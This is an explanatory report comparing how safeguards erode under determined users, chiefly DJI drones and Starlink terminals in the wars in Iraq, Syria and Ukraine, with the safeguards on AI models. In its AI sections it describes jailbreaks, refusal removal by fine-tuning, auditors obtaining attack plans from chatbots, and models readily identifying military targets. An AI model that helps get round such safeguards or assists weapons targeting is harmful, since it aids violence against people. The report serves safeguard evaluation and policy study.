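# How determined users repurpose general-purpose AI beyond its intended use

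## What safeguards are and how their erosion is measured

A general-purpose product can be used for many tasks, including some its maker never intended and some its maker forbids. Consumer drones, satellite terminals, vision software and large AI models are examples. Their makers publish rules on how customers may use them and usually add technical measures to enforce those rules. People with a strong motive, above all people at war, have got past many of these safeguards. The dates when they did so give a rough measure of how long each kind of safeguard lasts.

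The Mavic, made by the Chinese company DJI, is a folding quadcopter for aerial photography. David Hambling reports in CTC Sentinel (2025), the journal of West Point's Combating Terrorism Center, that soldiers on both sides of the front in Ukraine use it to drop grenades. DJI did not design the Mavic to carry a load, but its motors have spare power, and the steady hover useful for photography also helps soldiers aim. In a statement on military use, DJI (2022) repeated that it made products only for civilians and "unequivocally opposed attempts to attach weapons" to them.

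The same contrast exists for a chatbot. A programmer building a web shop and an engineer building a missile both need working code, and one AI model can write for either. Anthropic (2026), the American company that makes Claude, listed conventional weapons development among seven kinds of misuse it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* counts six such cases, in China, Russia and Yemen. Anthropic's Frontier Red Team points out that each step between finding a target and striking it has typically required trained analysts or engineers. The cases suggest that a model's ordinary skill in programming and data analysis carries over to that work.

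### Why a maker cannot foresee every use

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines general-purpose AI as models and systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks across different contexts. The maker of such a model cannot list and test every use, as the maker of a program that only reads X-rays can. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (2025) argues that this creates a problem for lawmakers, because the uses of these systems share no purpose, only technical properties such as model size and computing power, and those properties do not correspond to any particular harm.

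New uses also appear after release. A model is the trained network, while a system is the product built around it, with an interface, filters and tools. Bengio and colleagues give GPT-5 as an example of a model and ChatGPT as an example of a system. A customer who connects a model to new tools, or gives it new instructions, changes what it can accomplish. Tests of one configuration may therefore leave questions about another unanswered, as *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues. Fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on new examples, changes the model itself and can add abilities or remove refusals.

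Makers build safeguards against the dangers they expect. In *Mind the Gap*, Khlaaf, Myers West and Whittaker (2024) argue that debate has fixated on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons while armed forces were already using commercial models for intelligence, surveillance and targeting. Later tests partly support this criticism. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reports in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that biological misuse is among the best-defended domains and that safeguards elsewhere are often much easier to bypass. Terrill (2026), in *AI models easily coaxed into identifying military targets, study finds*, reports that researchers at the testing company Vals AI found that about half of commercial models identified military targets as soon as a user asked, and almost all did so once the user gave a harmless-sounding pretext. If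 a model complies with the first request, there is no technical safeguard to wear down, even if written rules forbid that use.

### The layers of protection

A safeguard, in the broad sense, is any measure that stops, hinders or detects a forbidden use, from a contract term to a technical block. A determined user is a person or group willing to spend time, money and skill on a use the maker forbids. The maker's ability to deal with such a user depends heavily on where the model runs. A hosted model runs on the maker's or a cloud company's computers, and users reach it through an account. Anyone can download, run and alter the trained parameters, or "weights", of an open-weight model.

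The outermost layer is the usage policy, the maker's written rules on what customers may do. Anthropic's covers more than ten categories of harm, including weapons, according to the catalogue of safeguards in *Beyond Training* (2026). A maker can change its policy quickly, but the policy alone does not prevent misuse. iFlight, which makes racing drones, concedes that it cannot influence how its products are used once they leave its control. The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* suggests that developers turn each "users are not allowed to" into "safeguards must prevent users from", and then gather evidence on whether the safeguards do so.

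Some safeguards limit who may buy a product or log in to it. DJI's resellers agree not to sell to customers who clearly plan a military use, and DJI says it will drop resellers who break the agreement. This kind of limit applies only once, at the point of sale. Almost a year after DJI announced a halt to sales in Russia and Ukraine, a researcher still saw its drones more often than any other make in footage and reports of the fighting, according to an NPR story carried by Michigan Public (2023). The maker of a hosted AI model can repeat the check at every login. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) includes identity checks in its example set of safeguards, mainly to make it harder for a banned user to open a second account.

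Locks built into a product restrict what its owner can do with it. Geofencing is software that stops a device from working in listed places. A whitelist allows access only to registered devices or users. Makers can often change such locks remotely because they keep supplying updates and cloud services long after the sale, as Gregory Allen noted in 2022 in CSIS's *Across Drones, AI, and Space, Commercial Tech Is Flexing Military Muscle*. In spring 2022, DJI offered to ground all its drones in Ukraine by geofencing the country, Fortune (2022) reported. An owner can stop the maker from changing a device's locks by keeping it offline or replacing its software.

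AI models have two layers of safeguards that a drone lacks. Refusal training teaches the model to decline harmful requests. A classifier is a separate model that reads requests or answers and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to give help its safeguards should block, and a universal jailbreak works on most harmful requests in a domain. The maker of a hosted model can retrain both layers at any time, though it may share control with a cloud company. Google, for example, runs its own classifier for child sexual abuse images in front of the Anthropic models it hosts. On an open-weight model, the user controls both layers. The UK AI Security Institute notes that basic techniques can remove trained refusals with few resources and that users can switch classifiers off.

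Account enforcement means finding and banning users after they break the usage policy. Anthropic's analysis of accounts banned for breaking the cyber-related parts of its policy covers 832 bans between March 2025 and March 2026, with violations found by automated safeguards and human investigators. This count excludes offenders who went unnoticed. Reuters' *OpenAI To Limit Weapons Information For Teens on ChatGPT in Violence-Prevention Push* (November 2026) described milder steps: automatically ending chats in which a user seems fixated on violence, and temporarily pausing accounts with several such chats.

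| Layer | Device already sold | Hosted model | Open-weight model after download |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usage policy | Maker can rewrite it, but has little hold over the owner | Maker can rewrite it and enforce it through the account | Licence terms remain; enforcement means going to court |
| Limits on buyers and users | Spent at the sale; resale escapes them | Maker can tighten them at any time | None once copies circulate |
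| Locks inside the product | Maker can change them remotely if the device connects | Maker can change them at once | User can remove them |
| Refusal training | Does not apply | Maker can update it remotely | User can remove it by fine-tuning |
| Classifiers | Do not apply | Maker or cloud company can update them remotely | User can switch them off |
| Account enforcement | Works only if the device needs an account or online service | Maker can suspend or ban at once | None |

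Developers stack these layers because each one misses some attacks. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) compares them to slices of Swiss cheese, in which one slice covers the holes in the next. Adding a layer helps only if it stops attacks that the others miss. Two filters that each miss one attack in ten will together miss one in a hundred if their failures are independent, but still one in ten if they both miss the same attacks.

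### Clocks and costs

Three lengths of time measure how fast a safeguard erodes. Time to first bypass runs from the safeguard's introduction to the first known success against it. An army that finds a bypass has good reason to keep it secret, so the true date may be earlier than the known one. Time to routine bypass is the time until ordinary users, not only experts, can get past the safeguard. That usually happens when somebody packages the method as a guide, a tool or a ready-modified product. Hambling describes a routine bypass, in which soldiers modified Mavic drones "on an industrial scale" to stop them broadcasting their identity and position. Repair time runs from the discovery of a bypass to a working fix. Clymer and colleagues imagine a developer that retrains its model and classifiers every 24 hours on newly reported jailbreaks. For an open-weight model, repair time has no end because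 the developer no longer controls the copies in use.

The time it takes to break a chatbot's safeguards depends on what counts as a success. In *Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans* (2026), auditors from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which works for Congress, describe getting a workable attack plan from each of four chatbots, Claude, Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini, in spring 2026. Each took less than 12 hours, although every platform refused requests, removed text or suspended accounts along the way. That July, in *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) tested 1,500 combinations of common jailbreak techniques against the same four companies' flagship models and found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. The model versions may have differed, but the results are compatible even if they did not, because GAO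 needed only one plan per platform, while Timm and colleagues counted a jailbreak only if it worked on at least three-quarters of the harmful requests in a domain. They also left out attacks that adapt to the model's replies.

The date on which a safeguard is bypassed also depends on when somebody tries, so a safeguard that nobody attacks can look durable for years. Measuring the effort or money needed to bypass it avoids this problem and fits what developers say they want. Google DeepMind's stated aim in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), for example, is to make access to dangerous capabilities "difficult or unappealing".

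Researchers express the price in several units. The UK AI Security Institute counts hours of expert work. It compared two leading systems released six months apart in 2024 and 2025: the first fell in 10 minutes to a weakness that was already public, while the second took more than seven hours and a newly invented attack. Clymer and colleagues would draw a curve for each tester, with hours spent evading safeguards on one axis and harmful requests fulfilled on the other, and then ask how many would-be attackers would put in those hours. *TRACE* (2026) reduces the matter to a fraction:

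cost per success = average effort per attempt ÷ share of attempts that succeed

If an attempt takes half an hour and one in ten works, a success takes five hours on average. *TRACE* divides this by the time it takes to get the same help from an undefended model. If that is three minutes, the safeguards have increased the time needed by a factor of 100.

Timm and colleagues put the average cost of finding a universal jailbreak by random search at about $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Dollar figures are easier to grasp than other measures, but they are also easier to misread. These assume an attacker who already has the team's toolkit, so they are better for ranking models than for predicting what an outsider would pay. For the two models that did not fail, the team could give only a lower bound on the cost. After 1,000 random tries without a success, the true success rate could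 still be as high as about 0.3% at 95% confidence, so a success might take about 330 tries on average, or far more. Similarly, when a safeguard has no known bypass yet, the time it has lasted so far is only a lower bound on how long it will survive.

The 10-minute result took little effort because someone else had already worked out the method and published it. Once a method circulates, the bypass becomes easier for everyone. The time to routine bypass is measured up to the point when an ordinary user can manage it.

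### Bypass, displacement and withdrawal

The clocks work well when a safeguard fails because a user gets past it, but poorly for two other kinds of failure.

One is displacement, in which a blocked user moves to another product with weaker safeguards. DroneXL's *Ukrainian forces convert Autel drone into Baby Bayraktar to surprise Russian troops* (2022) describes soldiers arming a drone from Autel, a rival of DJI. It flew about as well as a comparable DJI model, had no built-in geofencing, and did not show up on AeroScope, DJI's system for tracking its own drones. The soldiers could do what DJI forbids without breaking its locks. Timm and colleagues expect the same of AI users, who could "shop around" among models whose cost to break varies more than a hundredfold. Distillation, which trains one model on the answers of another, usually stronger one, gives users more models to choose from.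 Bengio and colleagues cite researchers who passed on strong abilities with as few as 1,000 examples, and warn that the method can also spread the abilities of closed models. The new model does not automatically have the original's safeguards.

The other is withdrawal, in which the maker drops or narrows its own rule. Khlaaf and colleagues described commercial AI laboratories already working with armed forces in 2024 to fine-tune general models on military data. A user in that position has nothing to evade, because the maker is a partner in the use. Technical tests will miss withdrawal because they would record no failure, and the safeguards might be as hard as ever for everyone else to bypass. The evidence for it is in contracts and policy changes.

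### War as a test of safeguards

War puts safeguards under unusual pressure. Soldiers whose lives depend on a drone will try modifications that a hobbyist would not, and they learn within days whether each one works. Allen contrasted the fast-moving commercial companies helping Ukraine with the US Defense Department, where software updates routinely take months or years. The number of users is also enormous. Hambling reports that Ukraine aimed to buy 4.5 million racing-type attack drones in 2025 alone. With so many people working on the same few products, a weakness is unlikely to stay hidden for long. Much of the fighting also ends up on video, which helps outsiders date events. The researcher NPR interviewed had examined more than 1,000 cases of drone use in about a year, though she could identify the type of drone in only half of them.

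The same conditions limit how far the results apply to peacetime. Clymer and colleagues' example involves a lone novice with less than $30,000, who might give up after a few weeks of frustration. An army can hire engineers, buy through other countries and wait. A lock that a defence ministry breaks in a month might still stop the novice for good, and withstanding a ministry is a much harder test than most AI safeguards ever face. Governments can also press or pay a maker to change its rules, which makes withdrawal more likely in wartime.

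Physical goods also behave differently from software. A drone is hard to recall once sold, but each additional one requires parts, money and a route to the front. The maker of a hosted model can change it for all users in an afternoon, though a blocked user can switch to a competitor just as fast. Nobody can recall an open-weight model, and copying it costs almost nothing. Durations from the battlefield therefore apply best to AI when the makers of the products being compared keep a similar degree of control over them.

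## DJI drones in Iraq, Syria and Ukraine

In January 2013 DJI unveiled the Phantom, a quadcopter that helped make consumer drones popular. According to the Center for the Study of the Drone (2016), a video released nineteen months later by Islamic State, the jihadist group that then held large parts of Iraq and Syria, showed that its fighters were flying one. The group used drones to scout, film propaganda and eventually kill. In October 2016 a bomb hidden inside a drone killed two Kurdish soldiers who were examining the aircraft, and by January 2017 Islamic State was publishing footage of quadcopters dropping small munitions.

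*The Islamic State and Drones* (Rassler, 2018) dates the peak of the group's drone bombing to spring 2017, during the battle for Mosul, when it carried out between 60 and more than 100 bombings a month. Military officials believed the bombings killed more than a dozen people in all, so the drones delayed and frightened troops more than they killed them. General Raymond Thomas, then head of US Special Operations Command, described a day in early 2017 when about 70 drones nearly halted the Iraqi advance.

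### The no-fly zones of 2017

Since 2013, DJI had used geofencing to stop hobbyists from straying near airports, prisons and government buildings. The drone works out its position from satellite signals and compares it with a stored list of zones. It will not take off inside a forbidden zone, and it slows and hovers if it reaches the edge of one, as Hunterbrook's *China’s DJI, World’s Largest Drone Manufacturer, No Longer Blocks Flights Over Airports* describes. A later update, covered by Fortune (2015), added live data on temporary restrictions, such as those above forest fires, and let users with a legitimate reason unlock some areas themselves.

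Between 25 and 27 February 2017, DJI extended its list of no-fly zones to large parts of Iraq and Syria, International Business Times UK reported. The company did so quietly. An outside analyst, Kevin Finisterre, spotted the new zones, and the press reported them in late April, according to Engadget's *DJI grounded its drones in Iraq and Syria to lock out extremists* (2017). DJI would not say whether a government had asked for the zones.

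The zones seem to have worked for only a few weeks. Rassler cites a Sky report of 4 April that the US-led coalition had tried to impose a no-fly zone for commercial drones over all of Mosul and that Islamic State was getting round it. If that was DJI's zone, as the dates suggest, the first reported bypass came about five weeks after the zone appeared. Rassler is unsure whether the group's methods worked, but the bombings peaked that spring. In June, a fighter near Raqqa told French journalists to expect 15 or 16 attacks on his side's positions by the end of the day. By September, reported sightings had fallen to seven for the month. US aircraft had destroyed drone depots, workshops and pilot schools over the summer, which explains the fall better than the February software update does.

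A geofence works only if the drone has a current list of restricted zones, can determine its location and runs software that enforces the list. All of this is on the drone, which the owner can keep offline and experiment on for months without DJI finding out. A bypass that works on one drone will usually work on every other drone with the same software.

DJI's North American spokesman, Adam Lisberg, said in Vice's *Why Is Drone Manufacturer DJI Trying to Fight ISIS?* that geofencing "was not designed to be undefeatable" and called it an advisory system. At least one company was already selling modifications that disabled the geofenced zones, so bypassing them soon became routine for anyone with a little money.

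In May 2017 DJI went further and required every owner to log in and activate the drone online. Otherwise, the drone would lose its live video and could fly no more than 50 metres away and 30 metres up. A Phantom 4 could normally transmit over more than three miles. The rule let DJI restrict a drone after selling it, at least if the owner installed the update.

DJI could not tell from the country of activation where a drone would end up. Conflict Armament Research, an organisation that traces weapons found in war zones, followed nine of Islamic State's commercial drones back to their sellers. In several cases, the drone was bought in one country and activated in a second before the group used it in a third. One was bought from an Indian website in August 2016 and activated in the United Kingdom that November, and it turned up in the Iraqi town of Tal Afar soon afterwards. To DJI, it would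 have looked like an ordinary British hobbyist's drone. Rassler adds that a user could have disguised the country of activation.

### Ukraine's appeal and the sales halt

On 16 March 2022, three weeks after Russia invaded, Ukraine's minister of digital transformation, Mykhailo Fedorov, published an open letter to DJI's founder, Frank Wang. DroneXL (2022) printed the letter and DJI's reply in full. Fedorov alleged that Russian forces were using DJI products to guide missiles. He asked DJI to identify and locate every DJI product working in Ukraine and to block those bought and activated abroad, particularly in Russia, Syria and Lebanon.

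The request amounted to a whitelist that would let only drones activated in Ukraine fly. Read literally, it would also have grounded any drone that a supporter in Poland or Germany bought and activated before sending it to the front.

DJI turned down almost all of Ukraine's requests. It said it received no user information or flight data unless the user chose to submit them, and could not verify where a user was. It also could not deactivate individual drones, though it could impose software restrictions on an area, according to South China Morning Post's *Ukraine calls on Chinese drone maker DJI to stop use by Russia*. DJI offered to geofence the whole country, which would apply to both armies. It warned in the same letter that geofencing was "not foolproof" and would not affect a drone whose owner never went online to download the new list.

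This was a bad option for Kyiv. Ukrainian units had used commercial drones to direct artillery at the Russian columns approaching the capital, so an effective ban would have hurt them badly. If it had stopped only law-abiding or careless users, it would have favoured whichever army got round it first.

On 26 April, six weeks after the letter, DJI (2022) suspended all business in Russia and Ukraine while it reviewed "compliance requirements in various jurisdictions". *Chinese drone maker DJI has suspended sales in both Ukraine and Russia* (Gordon, 2022) reports that the company called the decision a statement about its principles and not about any country. In Caixin's *Drone-Maker DJI Temporarily Stops Doing Business in Russia and Ukraine* (2022), however, a spokesperson said the review concerned export laws, including China's own. Igor Denisov, a Russian researcher quoted by the South China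 Morning Post, thought DJI feared that other markets, mainly in the EU, would shut it out through secondary sanctions.

All of these could be true at once. Euronews (2022) reported that by then DJI had also admitted seeing footage that appeared to show the Russian military using its drones, but had rejected Fedorov's allegation about missiles.

### AeroScope and the pilots it exposed

Remote identification works like a number plate sent by radio. A drone in flight broadcasts its identity, its position and its pilot's position. DJI sold a receiver called AeroScope that picked up these broadcasts, and airports, prisons and ports installed it to find intruders. DroneXL (2022) also mentions trials by Dutch cities. Remote identification makes a forbidden flight easy to trace but does not block it.

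At the front, anyone who could trace a drone's flight could shell its pilot. Fedorov alleged in his letter that the Russian army had brought long-range AeroScope receivers from Syria. As of March 2022, The Verge had found no confirmed case of Russian forces using AeroScope to hit a pilot, according to an article copied at techyes.pages.dev. The evidence was stronger by October. In C4ISRNET's *How Ukraine learned to cloak its drones from Russian surveillance* (2022), a spokesman for a Ukrainian air-intelligence unit says Russian forces could find his unit's operators and begin to target them within five or six minutes. How many operators died because of AeroScope is still unclear.

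Some Ukrainians also accused DJI of switching off AeroScope receivers on their side. DJI denied this but confirmed that some receivers there were not working properly.

DJI had also wrongly told Fedorov that the broadcasts "cannot be turned off", C4ISRNET reports. Drone researchers had shown in 2018 that they could be. DJI's claim to journalists that it encrypted the signal was also false, according to thevergetoday.pages.dev's *Dji discontinues aeroscope drone detecting system*, a copy of another article from The Verge. Ruhr University Bochum's *Security vulnerabilities detected in drones made by DJI* reports that practically anyone could read the pilot's location with fairly simple methods. Cutting off Russia's supply of AeroScope receivers would therefore not have been enough, because a skilled user could build a substitute. DJI stopped selling AeroScope in 2023.

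### Altered firmware on both sides

In early May 2022, about ten weeks after Russia invaded Ukraine, programmers published a free tool that stopped DJI drones from broadcasting the pilot's position. Front-line units were using it that month. An officer in Ukraine's 68th Jager brigade told C4ISRNET that he had heard of it from a friend in another drone unit, and other units had similar programs of their own.

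Experts had known of the weakness for about four years by then, but few hobbyists had a strong reason to use it. Once pilots' lives depended on it, its use became common within weeks.

From about June 2022, the officer and a drone researcher said, new DJI drones came with firmware that no longer allowed users to switch off the broadcasts. This was roughly a month after the public tool came out, but four years after the discovery. The fix only partly reached older drones. Some DJI measures could make hidden drones visible to AeroScope again, but pilots who knew this had good reason to refuse updates.

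Russian volunteers made a more thorough change by altering the firmware. A group called Russian Hackers for the Front appeared on Telegram in early July 2023 and a few weeks later presented "1001", its altered firmware for the Mavic 3. The firmware removed the identification broadcasts, the no-fly zones and the limits on height and distance, so DJI's 2022 fix had lasted little more than a year at best. Shakirov notes in *Hackers Disrupt Russia’s Drone Weaponization Network* that a converted drone could not be changed back.

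A soldier needed no technical skill to benefit, because he could hand the drone to a service centre. By August 2024 there were more than 400 of them, most in or near the war zone, according to the group's own statement in DroneXL (2024). The group also published running totals:

| Date | Drones converted, as the group claimed | Average per day since the previous date |
|---|---|---|
| 16 August 2024 | 100,000 | Roughly 250 since launch |
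| 2 March 2025 | 200,000 | Roughly 500 |
| End of May 2025 | 250,000 | Roughly 560 |

Nobody outside the group can check these numbers. Samuel Bendett, an analyst of the Russian military, questioned an earlier claim of 90,000 for that reason. Shakirov finds the totals plausible because 500 conversions a day is only one or two per service centre. That shows the network could have done the work, but not that it did. Even if the true figure were half as large, more than 100,000 drones would have had DJI's locks removed in less than two years.

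The group also added support for DJI's latest official releases as they came out. Its own firmware had reached version 53 by July 2025, or about one new version every two weeks. That pace makes it harder for a manufacturer to restore its restrictions by releasing new software.

The volunteers safeguarded their own firmware by supplying it only through special laptops at approved centres, apparently to keep it from civilians and Ukrainians, though there were occasional reports of leaks. The system also relied on central servers, which gave attackers a target. The Record's *Cyberattack deals blow to Russian firmware used to repurpose civilian drones* describes how unknown hackers broke into the servers in July 2025, put false messages on the laptops and shut the system down. The group told its centres to disconnect. Shakirov estimated that each day of the pause would delay 500 to 560 conversions,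 though Russian soldiers had other ways to convert a drone.

Defence Intelligence of Ukraine had already attacked a separate Russian conversion project in February 2024, and announced the result in *Rashists Suffer ― a Large-Scale Failure of Drone Control Software* (2024). These attacks temporarily disrupted the converters' work, which DJI's own updates had failed to do.

### Supply after the sales halt

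Five hundred conversions a day is about 15,000 a month. Unless the converted drones came from old stock, DJI drones must still have been reaching Russian forces at roughly that rate in early 2025, nearly three years after DJI stopped selling in Russia.

The Record reports that the Russian and Ukrainian armies typically obtain DJI drones through third parties. Few details of that trade are available, but Islamic State had done something similar under much heavier international pressure, using front companies and buying from at least 16 firms in at least seven countries. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Russian Military Drones* (2023) describes Russia's smaller tactical units as dependent on imported commercial and agricultural drones of the DJI type.

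A sales ban works better when buyers have an alternative, because some of the demand then moves away from the banned product. Demand for DJI drones mostly stayed with DJI. In a 2023 story carried by Michigan Public, NPR reported that no rival matched DJI on quality, price, ease of use and worldwide distribution together.

Ukraine has since tried to make its own replacements. Militarnyi's *First Thousand Ukrainian Mavics Went to the Front Line* reported that the first thousand had reached the front. But a thousand drones meets about one brigade's needs for a month, and the armed forces as a whole need tens or hundreds of thousands. In September 2026, *Ukraine unveils new Mavic alternative, but Chinese dependence persists* (Laichter, 2026) reported on a new model from the Ukrainian company Vyriy, which says the drone has about twice the Mavic's range. The headline indicates that Ukraine still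 depended on Chinese supply more than four years after the halt.

### The end of mandatory geofencing

On 13 January 2025 DJI stopped enforcing its no-fly zones in the United States, where it had blocked flights in them for more than a decade. The app now warns pilots that they are near restricted airspace and lets them decide whether to fly. DJI had made the same change in Britain, Germany, France and Belgium a year earlier.

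DJI gave its reasons in a second post. Regulators had never required geofencing, choosing instead to require remote identification and automated flight approvals and to hold the operator responsible. DJI's map of airport zones also differed in places from the US aviation authority's. Pilots with official permission still had to wait for a person at DJI to review their requests, which could delay police and rescue teams. Lisberg had told Vice in 2017 that a reply could take several days, which lends some support to the last complaint.

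Critics suspected a political motive because the US government had been treating DJI as a security risk. The Pentagon had put the company on a list of "Chinese military companies" in October 2022. DJI denied any link, and the earlier European rollout makes the denial more believable. US pressure on DJI has continued. *The FCC wants to ban DJI drones it already approved* (Popa, 2026) describes an August 2026 proposal by the US communications regulator to retroactively ban DJI models with laser scanners, thermal cameras or spraying systems.

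DJI's reasons are sound for airports, where most pilots want to obey the rules and the authorities can fine those who don't. They are weaker in a war zone, where aviation authorities could not enforce the rules against Islamic State. The only choice there was between a weak lock and no lock, and a weak lock at least makes each user find a way around it.

### Could DJI have done more?

DJI told NPR in 2023 that it "cannot influence how all our products are being used" after they leave its control. This is hard to accept as a general statement, because the company had drawn new no-fly zones over two countries from its offices in Shenzhen, and three months later it could cripple a drone whose owner did not log in. In 2022 it also changed the firmware of new drones about a month after a bypass became public. Allen argued more broadly at CSIS that executives whose products stay connected make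 decisions with military consequences "whether they acknowledge it or not".

The statement is much closer to the truth when applied to an army. Every lock DJI put on its drones was broken once soldiers had a reason to remove it. The selective block Fedorov wanted on drones activated in Russia would probably have been broken too. It might still have helped Ukraine in spring 2022, because the large Russian conversion service was more than a year away. But Ukrainian pilots had their own tool within ten weeks, and Russian programmers facing a sudden block are unlikely to have waited until the following summer. It seems Kyiv could have expected to gain weeks or a few months at most.

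Whether DJI could have carried out such a block is disputed. DJI told Fedorov that it did not hold the data, but the 2017 activation rule linked each drone to an account and was meant to match it with the rules of the country where it flew. Either DJI did not keep those records in a usable form, or it preferred not to use them.

DJI had political reasons for caution. China officially opposed sanctions on Russia, and grounding one army's drones would have meant taking its enemy's side. Vice raised a wider objection in 2017: a company that can ground drones for good reasons can also ground them over a protest or a factory farm when a government asks.

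Two other measures would have avoided most of these difficulties. DJI could have encrypted the pilot's position from the start. The Russian army would still have had its AeroScope receivers, but a homemade receiver would have been much harder to build. DJI could also have traced the sellers. Conflict Armament Research used nine recovered drones to show that Islamic State went back to some retailers over an extended period. DJI makes the drones and knows its distributors, so it could have done the same with every serial number that journalists and governments recovered.

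DJI says it is the only drone company that actively discourages combat use, but its resellers' promises not to sell drones for combat are more reliable if somebody checks them. Tracing drones would not have stopped smuggling, since Islamic State had many suppliers, but it would have made each new route harder to set up. Nobody could have defeated the tracing by changing a drone's firmware.

Better engineering could reduce the locks' weakness but not remove it, because a Mavic can fly without any service from DJI. A whitelist could work for Starlink because its terminals are useless without SpaceX's satellites.

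## Starlink terminals in Ukraine

Elon Musk's rocket company, SpaceX, runs Starlink, a satellite internet service that customers reach through a portable dish called a terminal. A terminal works only while SpaceX's network accepts it, so the company can cut off any terminal remotely.

Both armies in Ukraine came to depend on Starlink. Soldiers use it to stream drone video to command posts and correct artillery fire. A terminal mounted on a drone lets them steer it far beyond the range of an ordinary radio. The Insider's *No connection* (2026) estimates that Ukraine has about 200,000 terminals, only half of which arrived through official channels. Volunteers and soldiers bought many of the Ukrainian army's terminals with their own money.

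### The terms of use and the limits of 2022 and 2023

SpaceX's terms of use rule out using Starlink for weapons. *Elon Musk says Ukraine broke Starlink rules with drone strikes* (Silverman, 2026) quotes the version on Starlink's website in October 2026, which describes the product as "not designed or intended for use with or in offensive or defensive weaponry". Musk describes a looser rule that allows defensive use.

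SpaceX's early technical limits on Starlink were based on location. *Elon Musk Moves Against the Russians in Ukraine* (Shuster, 2026) describes how Ukraine's security service, the SSU, tried in September 2022 to attack Russian warships in Crimea with explosive drone boats. The boats needed Starlink for steering and live video. RUSI's *Musk ordered shutdown of Starlink satellite service in Ukraine* (2025) explains that such video helps operators identify targets. Two undercover officers had earlier carried a terminal past Crimea on a commercial ship and found that it worked along the whole route. On the day of the attack, the first boat lost its connection about 40 nautical miles from the target. Two more lost theirs at the same line, and the SSU called off the mission.

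Ivan Lukashevych, the general in charge, concluded that SpaceX had switched the terminals off. According to Fortune (2023), Musk replied that the regions "were not activated" and that SpaceX had deactivated nothing. He wrote that he had refused an emergency request to extend coverage to Sevastopol because it would have made SpaceX complicit in a major act of war. The successful test voyage is hard to reconcile with his account, unless coverage changed before the attack or the ship stayed further from the coast during the test.

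That autumn, terminals also failed among Ukrainian troops advancing in the Kherson region. Ukrainian officials later said the troops had moved quickly into areas that SpaceX had geofenced to keep Russians off the service, according to Fortune (2023). The Insider cites Reuters' sources, who said instead that Musk personally ordered the shutdown because he feared a nuclear response. If the officials were right, the geofence cut off Ukrainian troops because the front had moved.

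In February 2023 SpaceX restricted the use of Starlink to control Ukrainian drones. SpaceX's president, Gwynne Shotwell, accepted its use for military communications but said the intent was "never to have them use it for offensive purposes", Proto Thema (2023) reported. Musk said he feared a third world war, according to *Elon Musk insists he's restricting Ukraine's access to Starlink* (Hetzner, 2023). A Ukrainian military official told reporters that Shotwell's remarks were "strange" because everyone knew Ukraine used Starlink in combat.

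Lukashevych told Shuster that by the start of 2023 the SSU had already "hacked the positioning system" of its terminals so that Musk could not shut them off at will. If so, the first bypass of the location limits took about four months. But when Ukrainian troops crossed into Russia's Kursk region in August 2024, their terminals still stopped working at the border. SpaceX offers no service in Russia, and the restriction was still in place two years later, when The Irish Times (2026) reported that Kyiv was asking for permission to use Starlink-equipped drones there.

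The restriction on drones had little lasting effect over occupied Ukraine. The Kyiv Independent (2026) reports that Ukrainian forces increasingly used Starlink-connected drones in 2026 against targets 50 to 200 kilometres behind the front. SpaceX probably tolerated much of this. In January 2026 it showed that it could detect and disconnect a fast-moving terminal, which it had apparently not done before.

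### Smuggled terminals on the Russian side

Russian soldiers were using Starlink as early as 2023. Smugglers brought terminals in through Central Asia and the Persian Gulf, and volunteers passed them on to army units, according to Meduza's *Russia was never supposed to have Starlink* (2026). People in third countries let the accounts be registered in their names. Such a terminal could look to SpaceX like one that a foreign supporter had bought for a Ukrainian brigade.

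Evidence of the trade became public in 2024. By 2025 the terminals were widespread, and Russian commanders were watching live drone video and directing individual soldiers by radio or text message. Some units mounted terminals on horses to bring the internet closer to the fighting.

Russia later put Starlink terminals on drones. It had first tried to steer attack drones through Ukrainian mobile networks with Ukrainian SIM cards, but Ukraine disabled SIM cards that moved at high speed. In autumn 2025 Rubikon, the Russian defence ministry's specialist drone unit, began fitting Starlink to the Molniya-2, a cheap drone, which let it hunt moving vehicles 20 to 80 kilometres behind Ukrainian lines. Khimich (2026), in *The untold story of Ukraine's Starlink crisis*, dates large-scale use to December.

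On 26 January 2026 a Starlink-controlled drone circled over Kyiv for several hours. The next day another drone, reportedly also using Starlink, hit a passenger train in the Kharkiv region and killed six people. Poland's foreign minister, Radosław Sikorski, urged Musk to stop the Russians. Musk insulted him and replied that Starlink's terms of service did not allow offensive military use, according to Newser's *Musk's Starlink Cut Leaves Russian Forces Scrambling*. But Russian use had been spreading for two years despite those terms.

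### The speed limit

Mykhailo Fedorov, by then Ukraine's defence minister, presented Musk with evidence of the drone flights and proposed a two-stage plan. SpaceX had the first stage in place by 31 January. A terminal that moved faster than 90 kilometres per hour for two minutes restarted and lost its connection. The War Zone's *Russian Forces In Ukraine Scramble To Overcome Musk’s Starlink Restrictions* puts the limit at 75 to 90 kilometres per hour, just below the cruising speed of the drones Russia was using.

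SpaceX could introduce the limit quickly because it did not need to know who owned each terminal, but this also meant that the limit affected both armies. Shuster was about to join a Ukrainian drone unit when the commander warned him that the unit's terminals were cutting out above 80 kilometres per hour. That unit and many others grounded their drones until they could register their terminals.

The speed limit also did not affect most Russian use, because terminals in trenches and command posts do not move and slow drones stay under the threshold. The limit restricted one dangerous use while Ukraine prepared the second stage.

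### The whitelist

On 2 February Fedorov announced that SpaceX would disconnect every unregistered terminal in Ukraine. Digital State UA's *Ukraine is Securing Starlink Access* describes the registration process. Military units submitted their terminals' identification numbers through DELTA, the army's battlefield management system. Civilians went to public service centres, and companies were to use the government's online portal. Registration did not require anyone to give up ownership of a terminal or share a password.

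An individual could register one terminal online, but anyone with several had to bring them in person, which made it harder for collaborators to register large numbers from a distance. Ukraine compiles the list, and SpaceX allows or blocks each terminal at the network level.

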